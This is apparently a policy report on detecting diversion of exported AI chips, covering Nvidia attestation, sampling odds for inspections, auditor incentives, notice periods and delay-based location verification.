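A correct and fast answer shows that hardware of about the right power did the work, but not which chip did it. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about methods that check a computation's correctness. The inspector also assumes that the calculation ran on the server in the room, which is fairly safe if the server is disconnected from outside networks during the test.

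Researchers are trying to make such tests identify individual chips. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe a method that recognises chips from characteristics of the hardware. In small-scale tests, it re-identified up to 100% of them. The method would need much larger trials before inspectors could use it, and someone would have to record each chip's fingerprint before the inspection, ideally before delivery.

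### What the tests cost

The times below are rough estimates for one eight-chip server, with the inspector's equipment already set up.

| Test | Time | Who can do it | Disruption to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes | A few seconds | Anyone | Staff have to provide access |
| Reading the outer label | 1 minute | Anyone with a scanner | Staff may have to move pallets |
| Reading the chassis label | 1 minute if installed, 20 if boxed | Anyone if installed; two people with lifting equipment if boxed | Staff have to repack a boxed server |
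| Opening the chassis | 30 minutes | Server technician | The server is off, and a warranty seal may break |
| Reading serial numbers from firmware | 5 minutes if running, 20 if off | System administrator | Little if the server is already running |
| Running a known workload | 30 minutes | Engineer familiar with the chips | Customers cannot use the server |
| Attestation | 10 minutes | Engineer familiar with the chips | Usually little |

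Grunewald estimates that a programme of about 70 inspections a month would cost $2.5 million a year, or about $3,000 a visit. That might pay for a count and a close look at a few machines, but not for unpacking a whole warehouse.

### How attestation works

In attestation, the chip signs a message with its private key, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100* explains that Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The remaining steps follow *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), with an inspector doing the checking.

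1. Nvidia puts the secret key in the chip at manufacture and certifies the public key.
2. The inspector generates a long random number, called a challenge or nonce, and sends it to the chip.
3. The chip produces a signed report that answers the challenge. The report contains 64 records with measurements of the chip's state, which are short codes calculated from things such as its firmware and settings.
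4. The inspector checks the signature and then a chain of five certificates, which runs from the chip's own up to Nvidia's root certificate. An online Nvidia service shows whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
5. The inspector compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values for that firmware and driver.

The chip signs the report with a second key rather than the fused key. It creates the second key by combining its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, then certifies that key with the fused key. In step 4, the inspector's software uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because tampered software on the server could otherwise supply a false one and make a false chain look valid.

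Nvidia says the process proves that the hardware is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware. Any genuine H200 would pass, including one from a different sale, so the inspector also has to take the identity in each chip's certificate and ask Nvidia or the server maker whether that chip was in the server it sold to this buyer.

The meaning of a failed result depends on which check failed. If the signature or a certificate is invalid, the inspector has no proof of which chip replied. If only the measurements differ from the reference values, the firmware or settings are not what Nvidia expects, but the server may still contain the chips the buyer ordered.

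### Why the challenge must be fresh

If an inspector sent the same challenge on every visit, the owner could save the chip's signed reply from the first visit and present it again on the second. The signature would still be valid even if the chip were gone. Security engineers call this a replay attack.

If the inspector sends a new random number as the challenge in each test, a reply recorded from an earlier test will not match it. A 256-bit challenge has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody could collect replies to all of them in advance. The inspector has to generate the number and keep it secret until the test starts. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the challenge among the items in an attestation result, so the inspector can confirm that a result belongs to the current test.

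### Why the reply does not show where the chip is

The signed report does not contain a location and can be sent over a network, so a valid reply from Bangkok looks the same as one from Shanghai. An inspector who sends a challenge through the building's network and gets a valid reply knows that the chip exists and works, but not that it is in the building.

Someone working remotely can time the reply to set an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. An inspector on site can more simply connect a laptop directly to the server, unplug the server's other network cables and collect the reply. The laptop can then contact Nvidia's services over its own connection.

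There is also some risk that someone has copied the key from the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, and Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access could extract a chip's keys. Neither source describes a smuggler doing so. For now, attestation is far stronger evidence than a sticker, but inspecting the machine as well is still sensible.

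### Which chips support it

Nvidia supports attestation on its Hopper chips (including the H100 and H200) and its newer Blackwell chips (including the B200 and B300). Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* gives the same procedure for a single Blackwell chip as for a single Hopper chip. According to its release notes, Nvidia has also extended confidential-computing support to the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a card for smaller servers.

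Nvidia's free attestation software has a general mode that works on supported chips even when confidential computing is off, as many owners leave it. The software needs a running server with a suitable operating system and Nvidia's management software.

Attestation is a weaker test for older chips. According to *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, an exchange on Nvidia's developer forum, the generation before Hopper had little more than a proof of concept. That generation includes the A100, which is still controlled and appeared in both the Florida and Gatekeeper cases. For an A100, the inspector has to rely on firmware serial numbers and a known workload.

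Nvidia also offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which is free for owners. Nvidia says the service runs attestation daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper owners can use it for monitoring but need the separate software for attestation. An inspector who relies on the service should get the results directly from Nvidia, because a report downloaded by the owner is only as reliable as any other document the owner supplies.

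It is less clear whether an outside inspector can obtain a similar reply from AMD's Instinct AI chips, such as the MI325X. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* covers the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card. AMD also provides certificates that identify individual server processors, according to a page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. Neither product is an AI chip. The inspector should ask AMD before the visit and, if the answer is no, plan to use serial numbers and a workload.

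### A warehouse with 500 boxed servers

Suppose a company in Thailand has paid $150 million for 500 servers, each with eight H200s, and keeps them boxed in a rented warehouse. The warehouse has lights and ordinary sockets but no power supply for AI servers. Running all 500 would take about 5 MW.

The inspector can count the boxes in an hour or two and scan all the outer labels in about eight hours. Unpacking every server at 20 minutes each would take one team 167 hours, or about four working weeks, so the inspector has to choose which ones to check. Unpacking and opening ten servers would take a little over eight hours. This would reveal any empty shells or missing AI chips among them, but not whether the parts work.

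An inspector can still run electronic tests if the site lacks a suitable power supply. One H200 server needs about 10 kW at full load, which a hired generator can provide, and the inspector can test one server at a time. Starting a server, reading its serial numbers, running a workload and obtaining attestation from all eight chips would take about an hour, so testing ten servers would take another long day.

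Some servers will also start their management controller from an ordinary 230-volt socket while the main machine stays off. The controller can usually report the server's serial number, but the AI chips need full power before they can be queried. Inspectors can use this method to test more of the servers for working electronics with little effort.

If a generator is impractical, the inspector can take the chosen servers to a data centre. The servers should stay in the inspector's custody on the way or travel under numbered seals that the inspector checks on arrival. Letting the owner send them in unsupervised would be a much weaker check. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged mail-in inspections not secure enough.

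A chip cannot answer a challenge without power, so remote monitoring is of little use during shipping and warehousing. Avellar notes that remote checks based on a chip's response time offer limited visibility at these stages.

### Why long storage needs an explanation

The 500 servers contain 4,000 chips. If the owner could rent out each chip for $2 an hour, 70% of the time, leaving the servers in boxes for six months would cost about $25 million in lost income, or a sixth of the purchase price. A real cloud company would want to avoid that, so somebody there should be able to explain the delay in detail.

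An owner waiting for a building or a grid connection should have a date for installing the servers, and letters from the builder or electricity company that predate the inspection. The inspector can confirm both with that company. A buyer with hundreds of unopened servers will find it harder to explain why it has kept ordering more.

Boxed stock has already drawn attention at one company, Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware reports that a BIS inspection of its Malaysian data centre in late 2024 raised further suspicion. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) says its Nvidia orders were still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park, apparently the same site. US officials also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold.

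Hardware still boxed in a warehouse has yet to undergo the electronic tests. The boxes do not prove smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The inspector should record the serial numbers, agree a date for installation and return on that date to obtain attestation. The seller can withhold further deliveries until that visit.

### Protecting customers' data

Attestation lets an inspector check a chip without logging in freely to the machine, which a cloud company may reasonably object to if its contracts forbid outsiders to touch machines that hold customers' data. The attestation report covers the chip's identity, firmware and settings, so the inspector doesn't need to see the customer's files or programs.

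The owner's staff can also type the commands while the inspector watches and supplies the challenge. Regular checks can use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which Nvidia says cannot change the server's configuration and collects only data about the machine. Nvidia has published the source code, so the owner can check this. Running a known workload is more intrusive, so the inspector should do it on a server that no customer is using.

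### Downtime and warranty seals

At $2 per chip per hour, taking one eight-chip server out of use costs the owner $16 an hour. The cost can be much higher if the server is part of a large training run, because stopping one machine may interrupt the whole run. An hour's interruption to a run on 1,000 of these servers would cost $16,000.

The best time to test is at installation, before customers arrive. Engineers normally run new servers under heavy load for a while to find faulty parts, so running a known workload adds little extra work. Attestation then also gives the seller a list of the chips in each server, which makes later checks quicker.

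If the inspector arrives during a training run, the owner can make servers available for testing when the run ends or at the next maintenance period. Before leaving, the inspector should choose the servers to be tested, record any available serial numbers and fit numbered seals. A delayed test is weaker evidence of what was installed during the visit, so the owner should have to give a reason for the delay and a firm date for the test.

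Warranty seals are easier to deal with. In an exporter audit, the server maker may both request the inspection and provide the warranty, so it can send its own technician or agree in the sales contract that an inspection does not affect the warranty. A government inspector can ask the maker for the same assurance in advance. Reading the serial numbers electronically and obtaining attestation avoid the problem because neither requires opening the case.

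### Relying on the chipmaker

An inspector who tests Nvidia chips this way depends on Nvidia, which makes the chips, certifies their keys, publishes the reference values and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. Nvidia also earns money from the sales that the inspector is checking. Using another company's service may not remove this dependence. Intel's attestation service, for example, sends evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia for checking and cannot complete the test if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A long delay can also cause the challenge to expire, so the inspector has to start again.

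Trust in Nvidia matters less for checking a chip's signature than for checking its sales record. Anyone can check a signature with open-source software and Nvidia's public certificates, and Nvidia could defeat that check only by deliberately certifying false keys. To match a chip to a sale, however, the inspector has to accept what Nvidia and the server maker say about who bought it. The Supermicro case is a good reason not to rely on one company's sales staff for that information.

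Nvidia and the server maker could reduce the problem if each gave BIS or an independent auditor a list of the chips in every large order before it shipped. The inspector could then compare the two lists with the chips' replies, and neither company could change its list after learning of an inspection.

Other parts of the server can provide a further check. Nvidia's recent network cards support attestation, but Nvidia makes those too. AMD processors are more useful because AMD's certificates can identify individual processors if the server has the right security features switched on. If the server maker recorded which processors it installed with which AI chips, the inspector would have evidence from a company that did not sell the AI chips.

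## Choosing the sample, the notice and the inspector

An inspector needs about two hours to unpack an AI server, open it and test its chips. With hundreds or thousands of servers in stock, the inspector has to choose a sample. A larger sample helps only if the test can expose a dummy server. The result also depends on how long the owner had to prepare and whether the inspector had an incentive to find nothing wrong.

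### The chance of catching a diversion

Suppose a share *f* of the servers in a stock has gone elsewhere and substitutes stand in their place. The inspector picks one unit at random. It is a substitute with probability *f*, and the test exposes a substitute with probability *s*, so a single test catches the diversion with probability *f·s* and misses it with probability 1 − *f·s*. If the inspector tests *n* units, the chance of missing it every time is that second number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one substitute is therefore

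**P = 1 − (1 − f·s)ⁿ**

With a tenth of the stock diverted and 30 units tested, the chance of detecting at least one substitute is about 96% if the test exposes every substitute, about 79% if it exposes half, and zero if it exposes none.

| Share diverted (f) | Chance the test exposes a substitute (s) | P with 10 tested | P with 30 tested | P with 100 tested | Units needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
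| 0.10 | 1 | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |

Inspecting a larger sample takes more work but can make up for a mediocre test. It doesn't help if the replicas pass the test. If every dummy server in Company-1's warehouses had carried a sticker with a matching serial number, an auditor could have scanned all 2,107 units and found nothing wrong.

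Inspectors are likely to detect a large diversion by testing only a few units chosen at random. If half the 2,107 units in the August 2025 audit were replicas, opening and switching on five at random would have exposed at least one about 97% of the time. If only 300 were replicas, testing 20 would have given a 95% chance.

Some proposals for random inspections concentrate on the number of visits. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* estimates that 5,000 inspections a year would give BIS more than 90% confidence that nobody was smuggling enough chips for a supercomputer. By the formula, 5,000 perfect tests reach 90% when about one chip in 2,200 is missing, which fits a few thousand smuggled chips among several million. But if each test exposes only half the substitutes, confidence falls to 68%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a register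 of chips, also says random audits should be enough, because a data centre for training leading models needs so many chips. That is a good argument that *f*, the share of chips missing, would be large, but it doesn't address *s*, the chance that a test exposes a substitute.

The same problem applies to whole visits. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) models searches for hidden computing sites rather than checks of declared ones. In one scenario, halving the chance that a visit finds what is there doubles the inspections needed, from 24,112 a year to 48,224. In another, with larger hidden sites, the number more than quadruples, from 329 to 1,525. With only one or two sites to find, inspectors must return to places they have already searched.

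A large loss can also go undetected when every sampled unit passes. If 30 units all pass a perfect test, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 9.5% of the stock is missing. In a stock of 2,107 servers at $300,000 each, about 200 servers worth $60 million could still be missing.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that the inspector chooses the units at random and that nobody moves or reuses them during the visit. If the owner chooses, the owner can offer only genuine servers, which makes the result meaningless. If staff can carry a server that has passed inspection to another room and present it again, the inspector tests fewer different machines than the notes list.

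It also assumes that each test is an independent chance to catch a substitute, which may be wrong for replicas made to the same design. Suppose *s* is 0.5 because half of all inspectors would recognise this kind of replica and half would not. An inspector who misses the first replica will probably miss the others too. With a tenth of the stock diverted and 30 units tested, P is then about 48% rather than 79%. Using two different kinds of test, such as attestation on some units and a look inside others, reduces this risk more than repeating the same test.

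For small stocks, the simple formula gives a figure that is too low, because each genuine server the inspector rules out makes the remaining ones more suspect. The exact chance for a stock of *N* units with *D* substitutes and a perfect test is

**P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 20 servers, two of them dummies, and ten tested, the exact figure is 76%, against 65% from the simple formula. With 500 servers, 50 of them dummies, and ten tested, the two figures differ by less than half a percentage point. If the test is imperfect, the inspector works out the chance of drawing each possible number *k* of substitutes, multiplies it by (1 − s)ᵏ, the chance of missing all of them, and adds up the results to get the chance of finding nothing.

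### Drawing the sample

The inspector should draw the sample from the list of servers sold. A workable order is as follows.

1. Before the visit, the seller gives the inspector the serial number of every server it sold to the buyer.
2. On arrival, the inspector asks the owner to state in writing where each one is, down to the rack or pallet.
3. The inspector then draws the sample on a laptop that the owner has not touched.
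4. The owner's staff stop moving equipment, and a second inspector watches the loading bay.
5. The inspectors go to each chosen server, test it and attach a numbered tag.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests a similar way to check AI chips for tampering. Inspectors would name a random sample of chips by their unique identifiers, and the data centre would have to give access to those chips.

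Sometimes the owner will say that a chosen server is unavailable because a customer is using it. The inspector can agree to test it later but should not accept a different server in its place, because an owner who can make substitutions can keep the inspector from testing any of the dummies.

Some chips' numbers are missing from the seller's list only because the chips replaced faulty ones. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with 500 eight-chip servers would replace about 18 chips a year. If a chip's number is not on the list, the inspector should ask for the repair record and confirm it with the manufacturer.

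BIS relies on judgement to choose which shipments to check, and that judgement varies. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, found that one specialist searched back 12 months and another up to five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or use the agency's main targeting guide, and none made a risk assessment for their region.

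Targeting is sensible because it raises *f* among the shipments that officers visit, but the results are weak evidence about the rest. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, meaning the officer could not complete the check. These figures do not give a diversion rate, because the checks were not chosen at random and a staged inspection would be counted as favourable. Reserving a fixed share of visits for random selection would give BIS a better estimate, and companies with clean paperwork could still expect a visit.

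### Why inspectors give notice

According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, a BIS specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both of an upcoming check. The officer then arranges the date with the US embassy and the host government. BIS needs the host government's consent, and that government may want its own officials present.

Site owners have practical reasons to ask for notice. A data centre has to provide an escort, check its customer contracts and find somebody who can log in to the machines. An inspector who arrives unannounced at a warehouse may be let in by a guard but find nobody who can start a server, so some notice can make the tests better.

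But notice also gives a dishonest owner time to stage the inspection. The alleged preparations for Supermicro's August audit involved about 100 workers and a shuttle bus, and would have been hard to complete overnight. Shorter notice would probably have helped less in December, because some of the dummy servers allegedly already existed. Once an owner keeps replicas ready, the inspector has to rely mainly on a test that replicas fail.

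The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress were negotiating as part of the annual defence bill in November 2026, may not ensure that inspections are random or at short notice. It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether someone has diverted them, and lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that "periodic" does not mean random or short notice, so an owner could clear away evidence before a visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound on the wording quoted. The Commerce Department could still require short notice when it implements the law.

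Some proposed safeguards require advance notice. Avellar wants companies to submit inventory lists, rack maps and the names and credentials of everyone who will guide the inspectors. But a company asked for names a week ahead learns that a visit is coming. Companies could instead file these records with BIS and update them every quarter, so that an officer could use them at any time.

An officer who must announce the inspection date can still keep secret which servers the team will test and, if the host agrees, which of the company's sites it will visit.

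### Short-notice requests and simultaneous visits

Avellar also proposes that BIS choose chips at random from a register and ask the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The idea appeared earlier in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, and no inspector has to travel. BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock.

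The register does not exist yet, and the receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's number. Avellar rates the method highly and suggests starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, but researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged mail-in inspections not secure enough. The two views are easier to reconcile if the receiving office tests each chip electronically instead of relying on its label.

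Visiting several sites at once keeps a buyer from showing inspectors the same servers at each one. Suppose a buyer should have 300 servers in each of three warehouses but has only 300 in all. An inspector who visits one warehouse a day could see 300 each time if the buyer moves them at night. Three teams arriving at the same hour would find only 300 in total. The August audit covered three warehouses, though prosecutors have not alleged that anyone moved units between them.

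Simultaneous visits need more people than BIS usually has nearby. Tagging is a substitute that needs fewer people. The inspector puts a numbered, tamper-evident tag on every unit the team has tested, photographs the tag and records its number. If a tagged unit turns up at the next warehouse, or a tag is missing at the next visit, the inspector can ask about that specific unit. The team can also tag servers it has only counted, which prevents double counting but does not show that the servers are real.

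### Return visits and cameras

An early return visit is useful because the owner may relax once the inspectors have left. BIS can set the date by lottery, so that a recent visit doesn't make another less likely. With a 10% chance of a visit each month, a site has a 72% chance of at least one in a year. But repeating a weak test has the same drawback as enlarging the sample, because a replica that passed in August may well pass again in December.

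Cameras can cover the time between visits. Avellar compares them with equipment used by weapons inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material, keeps cameras at nuclear sites in containers that reveal tampering. In Iraq, a UN commission watched missile-engine test stands with remote-controlled cameras. For AI chips, Avellar suggests placing each camera in view of another and having them sign their footage with a built-in key. A laser scanner could also detect movement around the racks, so that a forger would have to fake both the footage and the scanner data.

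A warehouse camera shows whether boxes leave, but not what was in them when recording began, so the inspector should test the stock before starting the cameras. Seals on the doors or pallets cost less and do a similar job if nobody needs to enter the warehouse. They are impractical in a working data centre, where technicians open racks every day.

Avellar attributes the agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly to its heavy reliance on mechanical inspections of particular facilities. The agency later began using a broader range of information about each state. Chip inspectors have an easier task in one respect, because they start with a list of machines that should be present. But that list omits servers ordered under another company's name, as allegedly happened with Megaspeed.

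### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the plan Grunewald describes, BIS would accredit private export auditors and approve their audit plans. Importers of certain goods would have to hire an accredited auditor, who would report signs of a violation to BIS. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of a licence, or waive the licence requirement for some exports if the buyer used an approved auditor. It could penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

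Letting the importer choose the auditor takes the choice away from the seller's managers, one of whom allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case. But the importer is the company under inspection. An importer with something to hide will look for a lenient auditor, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Accreditation helps only if BIS can tell whether a clean result came from an honest audit or a careless one.

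BIS could reduce the problem by assigning the auditor and charging the importer a fixed fee. It could also repeat some inspections. Grunewald's plan involves about 70 visits a month for every million AI chips, or 840 a year, so repeating one in twenty would add about 42 visits a year.

Possible auditors include accountancy firms, testing companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, and manufacturers. Manufacturers know the hardware best, but they earn money from the sales they would be checking. They seem better suited to supplying technicians and records to an auditor from another company.

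An independent auditor can still make mistakes by relying on the wrong people. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to export audits and advises auditors to ask who supplies each piece of information and under what pressure.

Sales staff can introduce the auditor to the customer, but they should not choose the units to test, answer technical questions for the customer or write up the result. In the Taiwan case, the people who approved the order relied on an email from a manager who is now a defendant. The auditor should send the report, the photographs and the list of units tested directly to whoever decides on the next shipment.

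### Who can lift a hold and who sees the findings

The company can stop sales staff from lifting a hold by requiring the compliance chief to sign every release and record the evidence that resolved the original doubt. Sales managers could still submit evidence. If they appeal, independent directors should decide rather than the full board, since a board can include somebody like Liaw.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told a Senate committee on 3 December that Nvidia had recently created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on national security and export controls. These could give a compliance officer who has doubts someone to raise them with outside the sales department. How much they help will depend on whether the chief compliance officer can block a large order.

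Auditors' findings also need to reach someone outside the company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group presents this as a protection against government surveillance, which is a reasonable concern when data about customers' machines is collected continuously.

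Such a threshold would leave out some of the most useful inspection results. If the owner keeps an auditor out of a room, the audit is unfinished, but the auditor has no evidence of diversion. BIS would record one of its own visits as "unverified" if this happened. Private auditors should have to send BIS every report, including incomplete ones, at the same time as they send it to the client.

BIS would then have to review the evidence its officers collect. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 end-use checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other evidence in the agency's case system. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they could not even find the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without seeing the officer's photographs or emails, so they might never see a picture of a suspicious serial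 sticker.

### More officers or private auditors

BIS makes few visits compared with the volume of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications selected over five fiscal years, against more than nine million exports of all kinds to China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 14,600 exports. BIS had approved 23 of these verifications but never carried them out, and its managers learned this only from the audit.

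BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, according to The Next Web, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar doubts that even this would close the gap.

Grunewald estimates that 70 visits a month would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors went more often to sites with more chips. That is 840 visits a year, compared with the roughly 1,500 checks a year that BIS now makes for all goods. If an officer can make 100 to 150 visits a year, roughly the present average, BIS would need six to eight more officers for each million chips. Full electronic tests would take longer than an ordinary visit, so the actual number of officers needed would be higher.

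Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would still need 6 to 14 people to run the programme if private auditors made the visits. So for the first million chips, BIS might need about as many people to supervise auditors as to make the visits itself. The case for auditors grows stronger as the number of chips rises, because importers would pay for the extra visits and BIS would not have to wait for Congress.

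| Proposal | Who inspects | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More BIS officers | Government officials | US taxpayers | Needs host consent for each visit, and usually notice |
| Accredited auditors (Grunewald) | Private firms | Importers | The importer chooses the auditor unless BIS does |
| Return requests (Avellar) | Staff at US embassies and trade offices | Mostly BIS, with some cost to owners | Needs a register of chips and trained staff |
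| Regional units (CSIS) | BIS experts with seconded staff | Governments | Needs partners willing to share staff |

The last of these comes from CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, which also proposes that approved shipping companies tell BIS when a consignment fails to arrive within a set time, so that officers can make a spot check promptly. For a small staff, these checks would probably be more useful than the same number of extra random visits. But in the Supermicro case, the servers allegedly reached the declared buyer, so there would have been no late consignment to report.

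### Industry's objections on cost and delay

The chip industry has objected mainly to tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argued that the bill was not currently viable and risked doing more harm than good. These objections hardly apply to physical inspections, which BIS has made for years.

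Cost is also a weak objection to inspections. Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million a year for every million chips comes to $2.50 a chip each year. Thorough tests could make visits ten times as expensive, but $25 a chip each year would still be less than 0.1% of an H200 server's cost per chip.

Delay can cost much more. If 500 eight-chip servers wait a week for clearance, the buyer loses about $940,000 in rental income, at $2 per chip per hour and 70% use. A seller that holds every order for a week will lose customers to one that doesn't. These losses are a good reason to set a deadline for routine approvals and to keep longer holds for orders with a specific unanswered question. They are not a reason to avoid audits after delivery, because the servers can keep running while the inspector tests a few of them.

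CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare inspections with timing the signals between a chip and trusted servers. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them, according to Tavenner. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends using inspections mainly to investigate leads from the signal-timing system. Inspectors would then visit fewer sites, with better reason to suspect each one, and would have more time at each for tests that a replica cannot pass.

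## Checking location remotely after delivery

Location verification uses technical methods to establish where a chip is, or where it cannot be, after delivery. An inspector can query a running server from another country if the server is connected to the internet. The most promising method times a chip's reply to a computer at a known place. A fast reply can show that the chip is not in China, at little cost per chip, but it cannot identify the building the chip is in. A chip that is in a box or cut off from the internet sends no reply.

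In the known cases, missing replies to location checks would probably have been more useful than any replies received, because a buyer who says that thousands of servers are installed and running has to explain why none of them responds.

### Four ways to locate a chip

Satellite positioning works well for phones but fails in data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The signals are too weak to reach equipment deep inside a building, and AI servers do not normally carry a receiver.

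Software on the server can report its network address, which usually indicates a country. But many companies send their traffic through an office or a service abroad, so the address may show where the traffic joins the internet rather than where the server is.

The owner can also certify periodically that it can account for all its chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let a company headquartered in the United States do this, provided it kept "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the chips. This is cheap, and reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres, but a certificate from a pass-through company would be worth no more than a false end-user statement.

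In the fourth method, a trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a message from a known location and times the reply. The researchers at Georgetown's CSET call this ping-based location verification.

### From delay to distance

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The measured time includes the trip out and the trip back, so

**greatest possible distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond**

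If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,000 km. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would take at least 38 ms, so the chip is not there.

It is easy to forget to halve the round-trip time. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a set of exercises that uses delays measured from British Columbia in 2024, multiplies the full round-trip time by 200 km per millisecond, making the circle twice as wide as necessary. The exercises also use 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, which is a sensible precaution because radio links are faster than fibre. At that speed, the 10 ms reply puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still excludes Shanghai.

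How fast a reply must be depends on how close the trusted server is to China. The distances below are approximate and leave out small islands in the South China Sea.

| Trusted server in | Nearest part of China | Distance | Reply that rules out China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 1,950 km | Under 19 ms |
| Tokyo | Jilin | 1,050 km | Under 10 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | Under 8 ms |
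| Taipei | Fujian | 180 km | Under 1.8 ms |

The chip also needs time to prepare its reply, and every millisecond it takes adds 100 km to the circle. A server in Singapore has plenty of margin for this delay. If preparing the reply takes 1 ms, a server in Taipei has only 0.8 ms left for the network.

A long delay proves much less about a chip's location than a short one. Cables take detours and busy equipment holds messages up, so a chip in Singapore might take 40 ms to answer a server across town. That delay is consistent with any distance up to 4,000 km, so it would not rule out Shanghai. The trusted server can repeat the test a hundred times and use only the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion.

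An owner could delay the replies but could not make them arrive sooner than the distance allows. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that delaying a reply widens the area where the chip might be, possibly to the whole globe, and that a regulator can treat this as a sign of tampering. One slow chip may just have a bad connection, but if every chip in a data centre slows down in the same week, someone should ask the owner why.

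Several trusted servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Published tests of delay-based positioning have reached a median error under 100 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles, or 32 km, at best. Central Singapore and Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, are closer together than that. So the method can show that a server has not gone to Shanghai, but not whether it is in the declared data centre or a nearby warehouse.

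### Tying the reply to one chip

A fast reply shows only that something near the trusted server answered. If any computer could reply, the test would locate that computer and not the AI chips, which could be elsewhere.

The trusted server therefore sends a fresh random challenge, which the chip signs with its secret key, as in attestation. A chip in Shanghai could still sign a challenge sent to a site in Singapore, but relaying the challenge to Shanghai and the signature back would take at least 38 ms. The test needs both the signature, which identifies the chip, and the timing, which limits how far away the chip can be.

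Like attestation, the method fails if somebody has copied the key out of the chip.

### What CSET recommends

The most detailed public comparison of these methods is probably CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools, and geolocation, including satellite, network and delay methods. Its criteria are that a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

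Only physical inspections and delay timing met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods all fall short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Those methods include satellite positioning, network addresses and video walkthroughs.

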